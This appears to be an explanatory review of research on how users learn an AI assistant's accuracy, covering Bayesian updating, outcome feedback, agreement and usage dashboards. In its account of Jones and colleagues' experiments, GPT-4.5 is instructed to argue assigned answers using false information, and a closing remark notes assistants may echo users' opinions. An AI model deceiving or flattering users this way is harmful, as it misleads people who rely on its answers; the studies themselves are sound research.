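# Do people learn what AI assistants can do by using them, and do usage dashboards help?

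## What does it mean for beliefs about an AI assistant to be calibrated?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. More than a billion people use such systems each month, according to *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026). An assistant's wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones, so users have to work out for themselves when to rely on it, and most do so by using it.

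A self-employed bookkeeper who has an assistant draft emails to her clients and answer questions about tax can be wrong about it in at least four ways. She may misjudge how often its answers are right, how much time and effort it saves her, how often she uses it, or how well she would do the work without it. If she is wrong about how well she would do without it, even a perfect estimate of the assistant's accuracy would leave her comparing it with the wrong baseline.

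A person can make several of these mistakes at once, in opposite directions. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how participants said they would like to complete a set of tasks with how they then completed them. Almost nobody expected to use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. The gap between forecast and behaviour was significant on 8 of 12 easy tasks but only 3 of 12 difficult ones. Participants underestimated how much they would use AI and overestimated how much they gained from it on simple tasks.

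### Why an average is not enough

A belief about an assistant is calibrated if it matches the assistant's measured accuracy, or its measured benefit, on the task in question. The task matters because a belief can be right on average but wrong for each task. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of the bookkeeper's emails right and 55% of her tax questions, and she believes the figure is 80% for both. If she gives it five emails for every three tax questions, its accuracy across all her work is exactly 80%. Her overall estimate is then correct, but it is 15 points too low for emails and 25 points too high for tax questions.

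*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines three terms for this problem, developed for automation such as autopilots and paper mills. "Calibration" is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. "Resolution" is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "functional specificity" is how far it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. The bookkeeper's trust lacks both resolution and functional specificity, because a 40-point difference in accuracy doesn't affect her belief. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, likewise examines whether people recognise the situations in which a system is more or less reliable, rather than whether their general level of trust is high or low.

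Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, built an experiment around the same difficulty. Their 240 participants worked with one simulated assistant, scripted to be right on 30% of grammar items, 60% of travel-planning items and 90% of questions about pictures. A participant who estimated 60% accuracy for every task would have been right about the average but off by 30 points on both grammar and pictures.

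Averaging across people hides errors too. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tested people's own skill at judging AI-generated videos and found an average gap of under one percentage point between estimated and actual accuracy. The gap was small because weaker performers overestimated themselves, stronger performers underestimated themselves, and the errors cancelled out. Something similar can happen with beliefs about an AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) (DGP means "data-generating process"), participants who received extra information and those who did not gave about the same average estimate of the AI's accuracy, 68.2% and 67.0%. But the average individual error was 13.8 points in the informed group and 18.4 in the other. A study that reports only the mean belief can therefore miss both miscalibration and improvement.

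### Belief, attitude and reliance

A belief about accuracy is an estimate that a researcher can check against a count of the assistant's correct answers. An attitude is how a person feels about the assistant or plans to treat it, which includes trust, liking and the intention to use it. Reliance is what the person does with the assistant, such as delegating a task or accepting an answer.

Lee and See draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI more, because social barriers put them off asking a person. Anyone predicting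 their behaviour from a survey of their trust would have expected them to rely more on the experts.

Researchers have not always distinguished calibrated trust from appropriate reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that studies measure the two in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users go along with the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

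On every trial, Biswas and colleagues asked participants to estimate the AI's chance of being right and their confidence in themselves, both from 0 to 100, and to rate their trust on a five-point scale. Participants also chose whether to answer or to let the AI answer. This is a revealed choice, meaning recorded behaviour rather than a stated preference. Biswas and colleagues estimated that the odds of delegating were about a fifth higher when belief in the AI was ten points higher, and about a seventh lower when self-confidence was ten points higher. So beliefs about the AI do bear on reliance, which is the main reason to care whether they are calibrated, but they are not the only influence on it.

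### Scoring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often each happened. People with some experience of used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the cars. The percentages below are shares of all decisions in the group that saw only the AI's overall verdict.

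| | User follows the AI | User overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance (50.8%) | Under-reliance (24.2%) |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance (14.1%) | Appropriate reliance (10.9%) |

This group judged 61.8% of the cars correctly, but would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict. Across all four versions of the display that Mishra and colleagues tried, participants overrode good advice about twice as often as bad advice.

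Raees and Papangelis discuss a weakness of the table. People count as over-relying on the AI even if they would have made the same mistake without it. This is one reason 20 of the 22 experiments in their review had people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a more basic criticism. They argue that the four cells don't distinguish between having a wrong belief about how likely the AI is to be right and choosing badly given what one believes. Suppose a participant knows nothing about cars except that the AI is right three times in four. Her best strategy is to accept every verdict, yet a quarter of her decisions will still count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They measure the payoff lost, and separate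 the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. The four cells still fairly record how decisions turned out, but they are a poor guide to whether a decision was sensible when the person made it.

### From belief to choice

The bookkeeper has to choose before she knows whether the answer is right. The rule for doing so is simple to state: rely on the AI when the expected gain from it, less the cost of checking, exceeds the expected gain from working alone. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, turn this into a formal model, in which a worker who catches an error by checking then redoes the task by hand. If the AI itself costs nothing to run, their condition for delegating comes to

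V × [p + (1 − p) × d × q] − c − (1 − p) × d × W > V × q − W

Here V is how much more a right result is worth than a wrong one, p is the chance that the AI is right, and q is the chance that the worker is right alone. W is the cost of doing the task by hand, c is the cost of checking, and d is the chance that a check catches an error. The left side is the value of delegating, minus the costs of checking and of redoing the work when a check catches an error. The right side is the value of doing the task by hand. If the worker doesn't check, c and d are zero and the condition becomes V × p > V × q − W.

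Some invented figures show what the bookkeeper's mistake about tax costs her. Say a right answer is worth 200 minutes more than a wrong one, because wrong ones take so long to put right. Alone she needs 50 minutes and is right 85% of the time. A check takes 25 minutes and catches 80% of the AI's errors. The value of each option, in minutes, is then:

| Option | If the AI is right 80% of the time (her belief) | If it is right 55% of the time (the truth) |
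|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer unchecked | 160 | 110 |
| Delegate, then check | 154 | 128 |
| Work alone | 120 | 120 |

Her belief leads her to accept answers without checking them, which is the worst of the three options. Her belief about emails is also wrong, but if a bad email is easy to fix, she will delegate at 80% just as she would at 95%, and at most she will do some needless proofreading. How much a miscalibrated belief matters depends on whether it changes which option the person chooses.

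Huang and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. In their model, the best policy switches abruptly between working alone, delegating with checks and delegating without them. A small error in belief can therefore completely change the behaviour of a worker near a boundary between policies, but it doesn't affect a worker far from one. If workers believe that an AI with 65% accuracy is 70% accurate, more of them delegate when they shouldn't. If they believe it is 60% accurate, more of them do the task by hand. These results describe an idealised worker, and how far real people behave this way is an empirical question.

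Even a calibrated belief does not guarantee appropriate reliance, so evidence that a person's beliefs have improved does not show that their decisions have. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives a version of the rule for people who don't check the AI's answer: take it whenever your confidence in your own answer is no higher than the AI's accuracy. But if an employer can see people relying on AI and marks them down for it, a worker whose confidence is just below the AI's accuracy does better to keep her own answer, and she knowingly under-relies. People also fail to act on accuracy figures for less obvious reasons. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a set of hard questions right unaided. After learning that the AI had a historical accuracy of about 76% and seeing its answers, they got only 49.8% right. If the AI did about as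 well as usual on those questions, they would have scored much higher by copying it.

### Outcome feedback and usage feedback

Two kinds of information might correct the bookkeeper's beliefs. One is outcome feedback, which means being told whether the AI's answer, or one's own, was correct. Biswas and colleagues provided it in its clearest form by showing participants, after every trial, the AI's answer, their own if they had given one, and the true answer. With evidence like that, researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a belief should move and use the result as a benchmark for human learning. In ordinary work, outcome feedback is less consistent. A programmer can run the code an assistant wrote and see it fail within seconds, but the bookkeeper may not hear about a tax error for months, if ever.

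Usage feedback is information about how a person has used an AI, such as how often, when and for what. A usage dashboard is a screen or report that presents this information from the person's own history. Young adults in the design sessions of *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) sketched one called "ChatGPT Wrapped", with daily or weekly recaps of time spent and topics covered. Cheng and colleagues built a working tool of this kind, which analyses a person's past chats and reports how often they asked the AI to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job.

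A dashboard normally provides only usage feedback, because a chat history contains requests and replies but doesn't show which replies were correct. Cheng and colleagues study questions like "should I leave this relationship?" Nobody can mark the answers to such questions right or wrong, so they can't be sorted into the four-cell table.

This limits what a dashboard can correct directly. It can show the bookkeeper how often she uses the assistant, but not how often the assistant was right. It also cannot show how much time she saved or how well she would have done the same jobs by hand, because the log has no record of her doing them that way. Her decision rule depends on accuracy, time and her own ability. Frequency of use is not part of the rule, though it determines how fast the harm from a bad rule adds up. If usage feedback improves her decisions, it probably does so indirectly. She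 might learn that more than a third of her requests concern tax, feel uncomfortable, and carry on as before. Or the discomfort might lead her to check some of the answers against official guidance, which would give her feedback on outcomes.

Does experience with an AI assistant calibrate the beliefs that people in her position have about it? And does usage feedback make that happen faster?

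## How fast do people update when they see whether the AI was right?

Suppose the bookkeeper found out, straight after every tax question, whether the assistant's answer was right. Her belief about its accuracy ought to change, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. The calculation needs two facts about where she starts. One is her prior, p, which is the belief she holds before the new evidence. The other is her prior strength, S, which is the number of past observations that belief is worth. If S is 10, she holds her opinion as firmly as if she had already watched the assistant answer ten questions. After c right answers and f wrong ones, her belief should be

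(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

She treats her prior as S imaginary answers, adds the real answers to them, and works out what share of the total was right. This is the Beta-Bernoulli model, which assumes that the assistant's accuracy on the task never changes, so an answer from last month counts as much as one from this morning.

### How many answers an ideal user needs

In a hypothetical example, a user believes that an AI is right 70% of the time, but it is actually right 30% of the time. Her prior strength is 10, so her initial belief counts as much as ten observed answers, seven right and three wrong. Ten real answers typically add three right and seven wrong, which makes ten right out of twenty and lowers her belief to 50%. Her belief then changes more slowly, because each new answer is a smaller share of the total. She comes within five percentage points of the truth after 70 real answers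 in total.

Now take a user who, after each answer, closes only half the fraction of the remaining gap that the ideal user would close.

| Answers seen | Ideal user's belief | Half-speed user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 50% | 58% |
| 70 | 35% | 44% |
| 650 | 31% | 35% |

After ten answers the two users are only eight points apart. But the half-speed user needs about 650 answers to come within five points of the truth, more than nine times as many as the ideal user. The ideal user's error is inversely proportional to the total number of answers, real and imaginary, while the half-speed user's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that total. Cutting the error from 40 points to five, an eighth of its original size, therefore takes an eightfold increase in the total for the ideal user and about a 64-fold increase for the half-speed user.

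Even an ideal user learns slowly at the pace of ordinary work. If the bookkeeper asks three tax questions a week, she will need more than five months to see 70 answers. A user can also update slowly without making any error of reasoning. An ideal user with a prior strength of 50 would still be at 63% after ten answers. To show that someone updates too slowly, a researcher has to know how firmly that person held the belief at the start.

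### Moving half as far as expected

Biswas and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how fast people update when they see whether the AI was right. Each of the 240 participants did three tasks in random order, with ten questions per task, for a total of 7,200 trials. The AI was 30% accurate on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on pictures.

Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be correct. They then said what their estimate would become if the answer was correct, and what it would become if it was incorrect. The gap between these two estimates gives the prior strength S, because under the formula it equals 1/(S + 1). Someone who starts at 70% and would move up to 73% or down to 64% has a gap of nine points, so a prior strength of about 10. Someone with a gap of 25 points has a prior strength of 3.

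With p and S for each person and task, Biswas and colleagues could calculate how far each belief should have moved after each answer and compare that with how far the reported belief moved. They estimated a slope of 0.52, where 1 would mean that the two matched. Psychologists call this conservative updating, which means moving a belief in the direction of the evidence but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Many participants gave hypothetical answers that made no sense as a prior, such as expecting their belief to fall after a success, and the 0.52 estimate excludes those cases. Looser rules for including them, with an assumed prior strength of 5, 10 or 20 where necessary, gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49.

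The benchmark came from the participants' own predictions about themselves, and they updated about half as much as those predictions implied. The experiment can't show whether they learned too slowly or overestimated how much a single answer would sway them.

A slope of one half also doesn't imply the 650 answers in the table. Biswas and colleagues compared each reported change with the change an ideal user would have made at that point. If a user always moved exactly half as far as the ideal user, she would cover only half the distance. In the example, she would settle at 50% and never get closer to 30%, however many answers she saw. Ten answers per task are too few to tell whether real users would keep getting closer to the truth or stop short of it.

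Participants' priors depended a good deal on temperament. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a prior 8.4 points higher. People who scored higher on AI literacy also started out more optimistic, which made their priors for the grammar task less accurate.

Participants who ended one task with a belief ten points higher also started the next with a belief three to four points higher, on average. But this doesn't show that they carried beliefs over from one task to the next, because people who rate AI highly at everything will have high beliefs in both tasks anyway. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with themselves, the three-to-four-point difference fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. That comparison has just two data points per person, so it could easily miss a real effect.

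The better evidence, I think it is fair to say, comes from the random order of the tasks.

Task order was random, so any effect of the earlier task's accuracy on the next prior is a true carryover. The effect was significant but small. Participants who had just seen the AI be right 90% of the time began the next task with a prior about five points higher than those who had seen it be right 30% of the time. Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as a mistake because they assume the tasks are unrelated, but that assumption is debatable for a single assistant.

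The link between belief and delegation also varied by task. A ten-point increase in stated belief raised the odds of delegating by about 23% for grammar but only 12% for pictures, where most people were already delegating. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for pictures as for grammar. Participants may have learned something about the AI that their stated beliefs didn't reflect, or they may have found grammar easier to do alone, since the experiment didn't match the tasks for difficulty.

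### Most reports did not move at all

The slope of one half is an average over thousands of reports. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that participants' reported beliefs did not change at all after 67.3% of trials, and changed by less than five points after another 9.1%. Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.949, close to the ideal.

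The original result suggested that people update slowly because they take in every answer but give it half its proper weight. The reanalysis suggests that people usually report no change, and that when they do report one, it is about the right size. If the bookkeeper gives every answer half its weight, seeing more answers will steadily improve her belief. But if most answers don't change her belief at all, seeing more may help little, and she may need something that makes her notice them. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing running totals and prompts to reflect, but have not yet done so.

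Participants were more likely to change their reported belief when the outcome surprised them. The odds of a change were nearly four times as high when the outcome completely contradicted their belief as when it completely matched it. Participants who never changed a report in all 30 trials had seen outcomes just as surprising as everyone else's. They also had room to improve, since their reported beliefs were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. The other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

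A participant's belief can change without her report changing, so the data don't show that people learn almost perfectly a third of the time and not at all otherwise. Suppose her belief falls by two points after each of five answers, but she leaves the slider alone until the fifth, when she moves it by ten. Her first four reports would add to the 67.3%, and the fifth would push up the 0.949 because it would look like a strong reaction to one answer when it reflects all five. Biswas and colleagues therefore treat the 0.949 as a description of the reports that moved, not as a rate of learning.

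The ideal changes are also so small that a person who rounds to the nearest ten would leave most of them unreported. In the worked example, a wrong first answer should lower the user's belief by about six points and a right one should raise it by less than three. By the tenth answer, the change is about two and a half points either way. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) raises a related problem from research on probability judgements. Sudden jumps in what people report may be an artefact of experiments in which changing an answer takes more effort than leaving it alone.

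Better incentives might not solve this, because reports can stay the same even when people are paid for accuracy. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants earned money for accurately reporting how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21. When the AI agreed that the person was over 21, the average report stopped moving once participants were more than about 62% sure, though it had plenty of room to rise. These reports were about the photograph, not the AI's accuracy, and participants weren't told the person's true age.

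Some people seem consistently less likely to update than others. Biswas and colleagues fitted a range of models to each participant's reports in each task, and the "no change" model fit best in 35.5% of cases. It fit best in all three tasks for 42 participants and in none for 125. The standard Bayesian model fit best in only six of 656 cases. These classifications are rough, though. When the researchers tested their method on ten-answer sequences simulated from a known model, it correctly identified "no change" 60% of the time and most other models far less often.

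### Learning to read a confidence score

One way to avoid the problem with sliders is to look at people's choices. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right, 50 times each. On every trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. They marked the verdict correct or wrong and immediately found out whether they were right.

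The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder didn't help. The AI was right half the time, so accepting every answer would score 50%. Participants could do better only through discrimination, which means telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and their only clue was the AI's confidence score. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of confidence score. A person who fully understood how these worked could have scored 97%.

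| AI's confidence score | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: high when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident: too high throughout | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident: too low throughout | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: low when right, high when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned a great deal in a session of about nine minutes. An AI that exaggerated its confidence misled them at first, but by the end they did as well with it as with the standard AI.

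Li and Steyvers explain this with a rule in which a person adjusts two quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far she trusts the AI regardless of its score. Confidence sensitivity, w, is how much weight she gives to the score. If the AI reports confidence c, the chance v that she gives it of being right follows from

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Once she sees whether the AI was right, she calculates her prediction error, which is 1 − v if it was right and −v if it was wrong. She changes b by the error times a learning rate. She changes w by the error times a second learning rate times log(c / (1 − c)), so she learns little about how to read scores when the score is near 50%.

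Using rounded averages from the fitted model, suppose a participant starts with b = 0.6 and w = 0.69. The AI reports 90% confidence, so she gives it an 89% chance of being right, but it is wrong. Li and Steyvers estimated learning rates of 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after errors by the overconfident AI, so her b drops to 0.19 and her w to 0.59. If the AI next reports 90% confidence, she will give it an 82% chance of being right, down from 89%. If it reports 50%, she will give it a 55% chance, down from 65%.

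With the overconfident AI, participants changed their baseline trust faster after errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after successes (0.29). With the underconfident AI, they changed it faster after successes (0.51) than after errors (0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people give most weight to the most informative outcomes, such as a mistake by an AI that had sounded certain. That is plausible, but the exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the model fits six quantities to each person's 50 yes-or-no judgements and matches 75% of them.

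Unlike the ideal Bayesian user in the worked example, who reacts less and less as the evidence builds up, a person with a fixed learning rate keeps reacting just as strongly to each new error, so recent outcomes count for more than old ones. Strickland and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an automated aid whose reliability changed without warning. The students' estimates lagged behind the changes and were strongly affected by the latest outcome. Giving extra weight to recent outcomes is a mistake if accuracy never changes, but it may be quite sensible when the developer keeps replacing the assistant's underlying model.

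The reversed score was much harder to learn. In the last twenty trials, 44% of participants in that group were still at 60% accuracy or below, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Everyone tended to start by assuming that a higher score meant a better answer. Those who learned otherwise changed their sensitivity quickly after the AI's errors, at a rate of 0.50, while the others barely changed it, at 0.015. The reversed-score group's average of 69% therefore describes few of its members well, and the same was true of the average slope of one half in the earlier experiment.

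The difference in measurement is probably part of why people learned so well here, when two-thirds of belief reports in the other experiment didn't change. Participants here had to choose between "correct" and "wrong", whereas those in the other experiment could leave a slider where it was. They also had five times as many trials on one task, and their only job was to judge the AI. The two experiments also tested different knowledge. Biswas and colleagues asked how often the AI was right overall, whereas Li and Steyvers tested whether people could tell when it was right. A person could be good at one and poor at the other, so the results don't contradict each other.

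The bookkeeper's situation is less favourable than either. Her assistant's replies don't usually come with a percentage, and she rarely learns right away whether they were correct. The second difference may matter more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants matched their reliance to the AI's reliability when they received outcome feedback, but showed no significant sign of doing so without it.

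### The same record from an AI, a person or dice

People might also update differently because the source is an AI. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested this by showing people the same evidence and changing only its stated source. They recruited 900 people and analysed 810, after dropping the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 records, each with eight successes and failures, and decided after each record whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group was told the records were an AI's predictions of share prices, another that they were a human forecaster's predictions, and a third that they were rolls of dice against an unknown threshold.

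Every record had a second version with the successes and failures swapped. Herold and colleagues found that people counted on a success more often after the mostly successful version than after the mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 0.608 for the human forecaster, 0.560 for the AI and 0.296 for the dice.

People reacted slightly more strongly to the human's record than to the AI's. The difference was significant in a regression on all the decisions but not in a rank test on each person's average reaction, so it is weak evidence that people are slower to learn about an AI than about a person. The gap between the AI and the dice was large and significant in both tests. This is a little odd, because a run of successes suggests that the threshold is easy to beat, which gave the dice group good reason to update too. Many of them seem to have expected luck to even out, since they were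 less inclined to count on a success when the successes had come late in the record. That effect was much weaker for the AI and the human.

Someone who started with a prior of 50% and applied Bayes' rule would count on a success after every mostly successful record and after no others, which gives a score of 1. All three groups scored well below 1. But a person with a firm prior above or below 50% could reasonably update less, and Herold and colleagues did not measure how firm people's priors were, so the low scores don't prove that people updated too little.

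### After a run of confident errors

A single bad episode can set back a belief that was otherwise improving. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, where people played a 60-question betting game with a simulated question-answering AI. Players saw the AI's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was correct, and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. The questions had invented premises, so players couldn't look up the answers.

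For one group, the AI's confidence was a fair guide to whether it was right throughout the game. Another group saw ten normal questions, then five on which the AI was highly confident and wrong, then 45 normal ones. Bets averaged 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second, where they stayed low until the end of the game. Five correct answers given with low confidence lowered bets less.

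Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this as very slow recovery, but Bayes' rule requires some slowness. Take an ideal user with a prior of 70% and a prior strength of 10, and an AI that is normally right 70% of the time. The five errors would lower her estimate of the AI's accuracy to 56%, and after the other 45 questions it would still be only 65%. These figures are again calculated rather than observed, and they leave out the confidence scores, which players could have used to do better. Outside the five errors, the AI's confidence never went above 85%, so a careful player could have learned to distrust only the very highest scores and kept betting freely on the rest.

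In another test, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors from none to nine. One error had no significant effect on bets, but three did. After nine errors, players judged the AI correctly 72% of the time up to the fortieth question and 84% of the time after it, but their bets rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. Since players were betting on their own verdicts, this suggests that their skill at judging the AI recovered before their confidence in that skill did.

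Players also bet less on the subject in which the AI had made no confident errors. When those errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, players cut their bets by about 0.9 cents on that subject and by about 0.5 cents on the other.

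## What do people learn when nothing tells them whether the AI was right?

Suppose the assistant tells the bookkeeper that a client can deduct the cost of a home office. She files the return and nobody objects. That is weak evidence that the answer was right, because the tax authority may never check the return. If it does object two years later, she may not remember that the advice came from the assistant.

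People often ask an assistant about something because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues give several more reasons why people rarely find out whether an assistant was right. Financial, dietary and career advice can take months or years to prove good or bad. A job application can fail for many reasons, so a rejection is poor evidence about the assistant's help. Historical, political and interpersonal questions may never get a settled answer.

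Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, add that acting on advice can prevent people from finding out whether it was right. A college that follows a model's advice to reject an applicant never sees how that applicant would have done. Likewise, if the assistant wrongly tells the bookkeeper that an expense isn't deductible, she won't claim it, and probably nobody will tell her that she could have.

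### Four wrong answers in a row

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people's reliance on an AI adviser changes over several conversations, with and without this feedback. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. Participants answered all 30, rated their confidence, discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text, and then answered those five again. The conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one minute.

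In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's own answer, and the main measure was how often participants switched answers.

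In Experiment 1, 123 undergraduates saw the correct answer after each conversation. They felt very unsure about the final question, with an average confidence of 21%. They switched answers 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

The 61% is more reasonable than it looks. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. Four errors are also not much evidence. An ideal user with a prior of 70% and a prior strength of 10 starts as if the adviser had already got seven of 10 answers right. After four errors, that becomes seven of 14, so the user would still give the adviser a 50% chance of being right. The students' own answers to the final questions were right about half the time, so such a user would have had little to lose by switching. The students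 had still learned something about the advisers, since they rated the always-wrong one 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and the always-right one 4.1.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. They switched 90% of the time for the always-right adviser, 88% for the half-right one and 89% for the always-wrong one. The rate did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

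Those two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Some students had conversations, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer. The table gives the share who switched.

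| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference. Without it, students followed the always-wrong adviser slightly more often in conversation, but the difference was not significant. Conversations were much more persuasive than hints overall (42% against 17%), but they didn't significantly increase the effect of the adviser's record on switching. Jones and colleagues think people may have learned whether the adviser's answer predicted the truth well, as they might with any other signal.

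Feedback didn't help everyone on the final question, when the adviser gave a wrong answer. Among students whose adviser had always been right until then, 67% of those who got feedback switched to the wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Feedback had given the first group good reason to trust the adviser.

### Noticing an error without losing trust

Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, participants switched to the AI's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them. After it had given four right answers, they switched 90% of the time, which was not a significant rise. A fairer comparison, in which the AI was equally likely to be right at both points, showed a significant rise from 74% to 90%, but Jones and colleagues had not planned it in advance. After a mix of right and wrong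 answers, participants switched 55% of the time. They seem to have learned mostly by losing trust after the AI made errors, which requires finding out about the errors.

Students without feedback did catch some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But students who had just resisted some claims from an adviser that was always wrong were no more resistant on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, the bookkeeper might correct a filing date she happens to know and then accept the next answer without questioning it.

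Even this partial protection depends on knowing the subject. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim from the AI than a true one, compared with about one point for people who were 50% confident.

Experiment 4 also compared the AI with human advisers, using 263 decision-makers recruited online. Decision-makers agreed with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. This is weak evidence that people trust AI more than they trust other people, because the human advisers were fellow participants who had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they understood it. Professionals advising in their own field would presumably have been more persuasive. The human advisers' messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. The instructions called both kinds of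 adviser "an advisor", although 94% of those who talked to the AI worked out what it was.

The artificial set-up also limits what the experiments show about ordinary assistants. A real assistant usually makes mistakes while trying to answer correctly, and it might hedge or back down when challenged. Many users have no answer of their own for it to argue against. The experiments without feedback used only undergraduates from one American university, who earned nothing extra for being right, and five short conversations are a poor model of months of use. Still, the difference between feedback and no feedback remained when participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Without feedback, the adviser in Experiment 2 that was right half the time was also as persuasive as one that was always right, and its accuracy was not far from that of an assistant that gets 55% of tax questions right.

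### Agreement as a substitute for the truth

People who can't find out the right answer can still compare the AI's answer with their own. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) studied this with human advisers. Participants without feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, but not in advisers who were more accurate. Agreement mattered even to participants who did receive feedback.

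Lu and Yin found much the same with AI. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases. Each worker saw predictions from one of three models, each of which was right 70% of the time. The models matched the majority's opinion on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, and workers weren't told which predictions were correct. All three models then gave identical predictions on ten harder cases. Workers who had seen the most agreement followed the model significantly more than those who had seen the least, and they thought it was more accurate. The trend in following the model was similar for its right and wrong predictions.

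Judging an AI by agreement can be perfectly sensible. Suppose the bookkeeper's tax questions all have yes-or-no answers. She is right with probability q, the AI is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose a user believes the AI is right 80% of the time, when it is right only 55% of the time. The accuracy of her own answers determines whether she can discover her mistake from how often the AI's answers match hers.

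| How often she is right | Agreement if the AI is right 80% of the time | Agreement if it is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (she works the answer out) | 71% | 54% |
| 50% (she guesses) | 50% | 50% |
| 30% (she has a misconception) | 38% | 48% |

A user who works out the answers by hand will probably notice after about 50 questions that the AI disagrees with her more than it should. If she guesses, the AI's agreement with her is no evidence that it is accurate. If she has a misconception, a worse AI will agree with her more often than a better one.

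Even her careful answers won't help her much in judging the AI if they both make the same mistakes. Suppose she gets 15 questions in 100 wrong, and the AI makes the same 15 mistakes and another 30. The AI is right on 55 questions but agrees with her on 70, about what she would expect from an independent AI that was right 80% of the time. Shared mistakes are quite likely if she and the AI have learned from the same sources. An assistant may also agree with an opinion she reveals in her question. Lu and Yin's most agreeable model was an extreme case, since it repeated every mistake the majority made.

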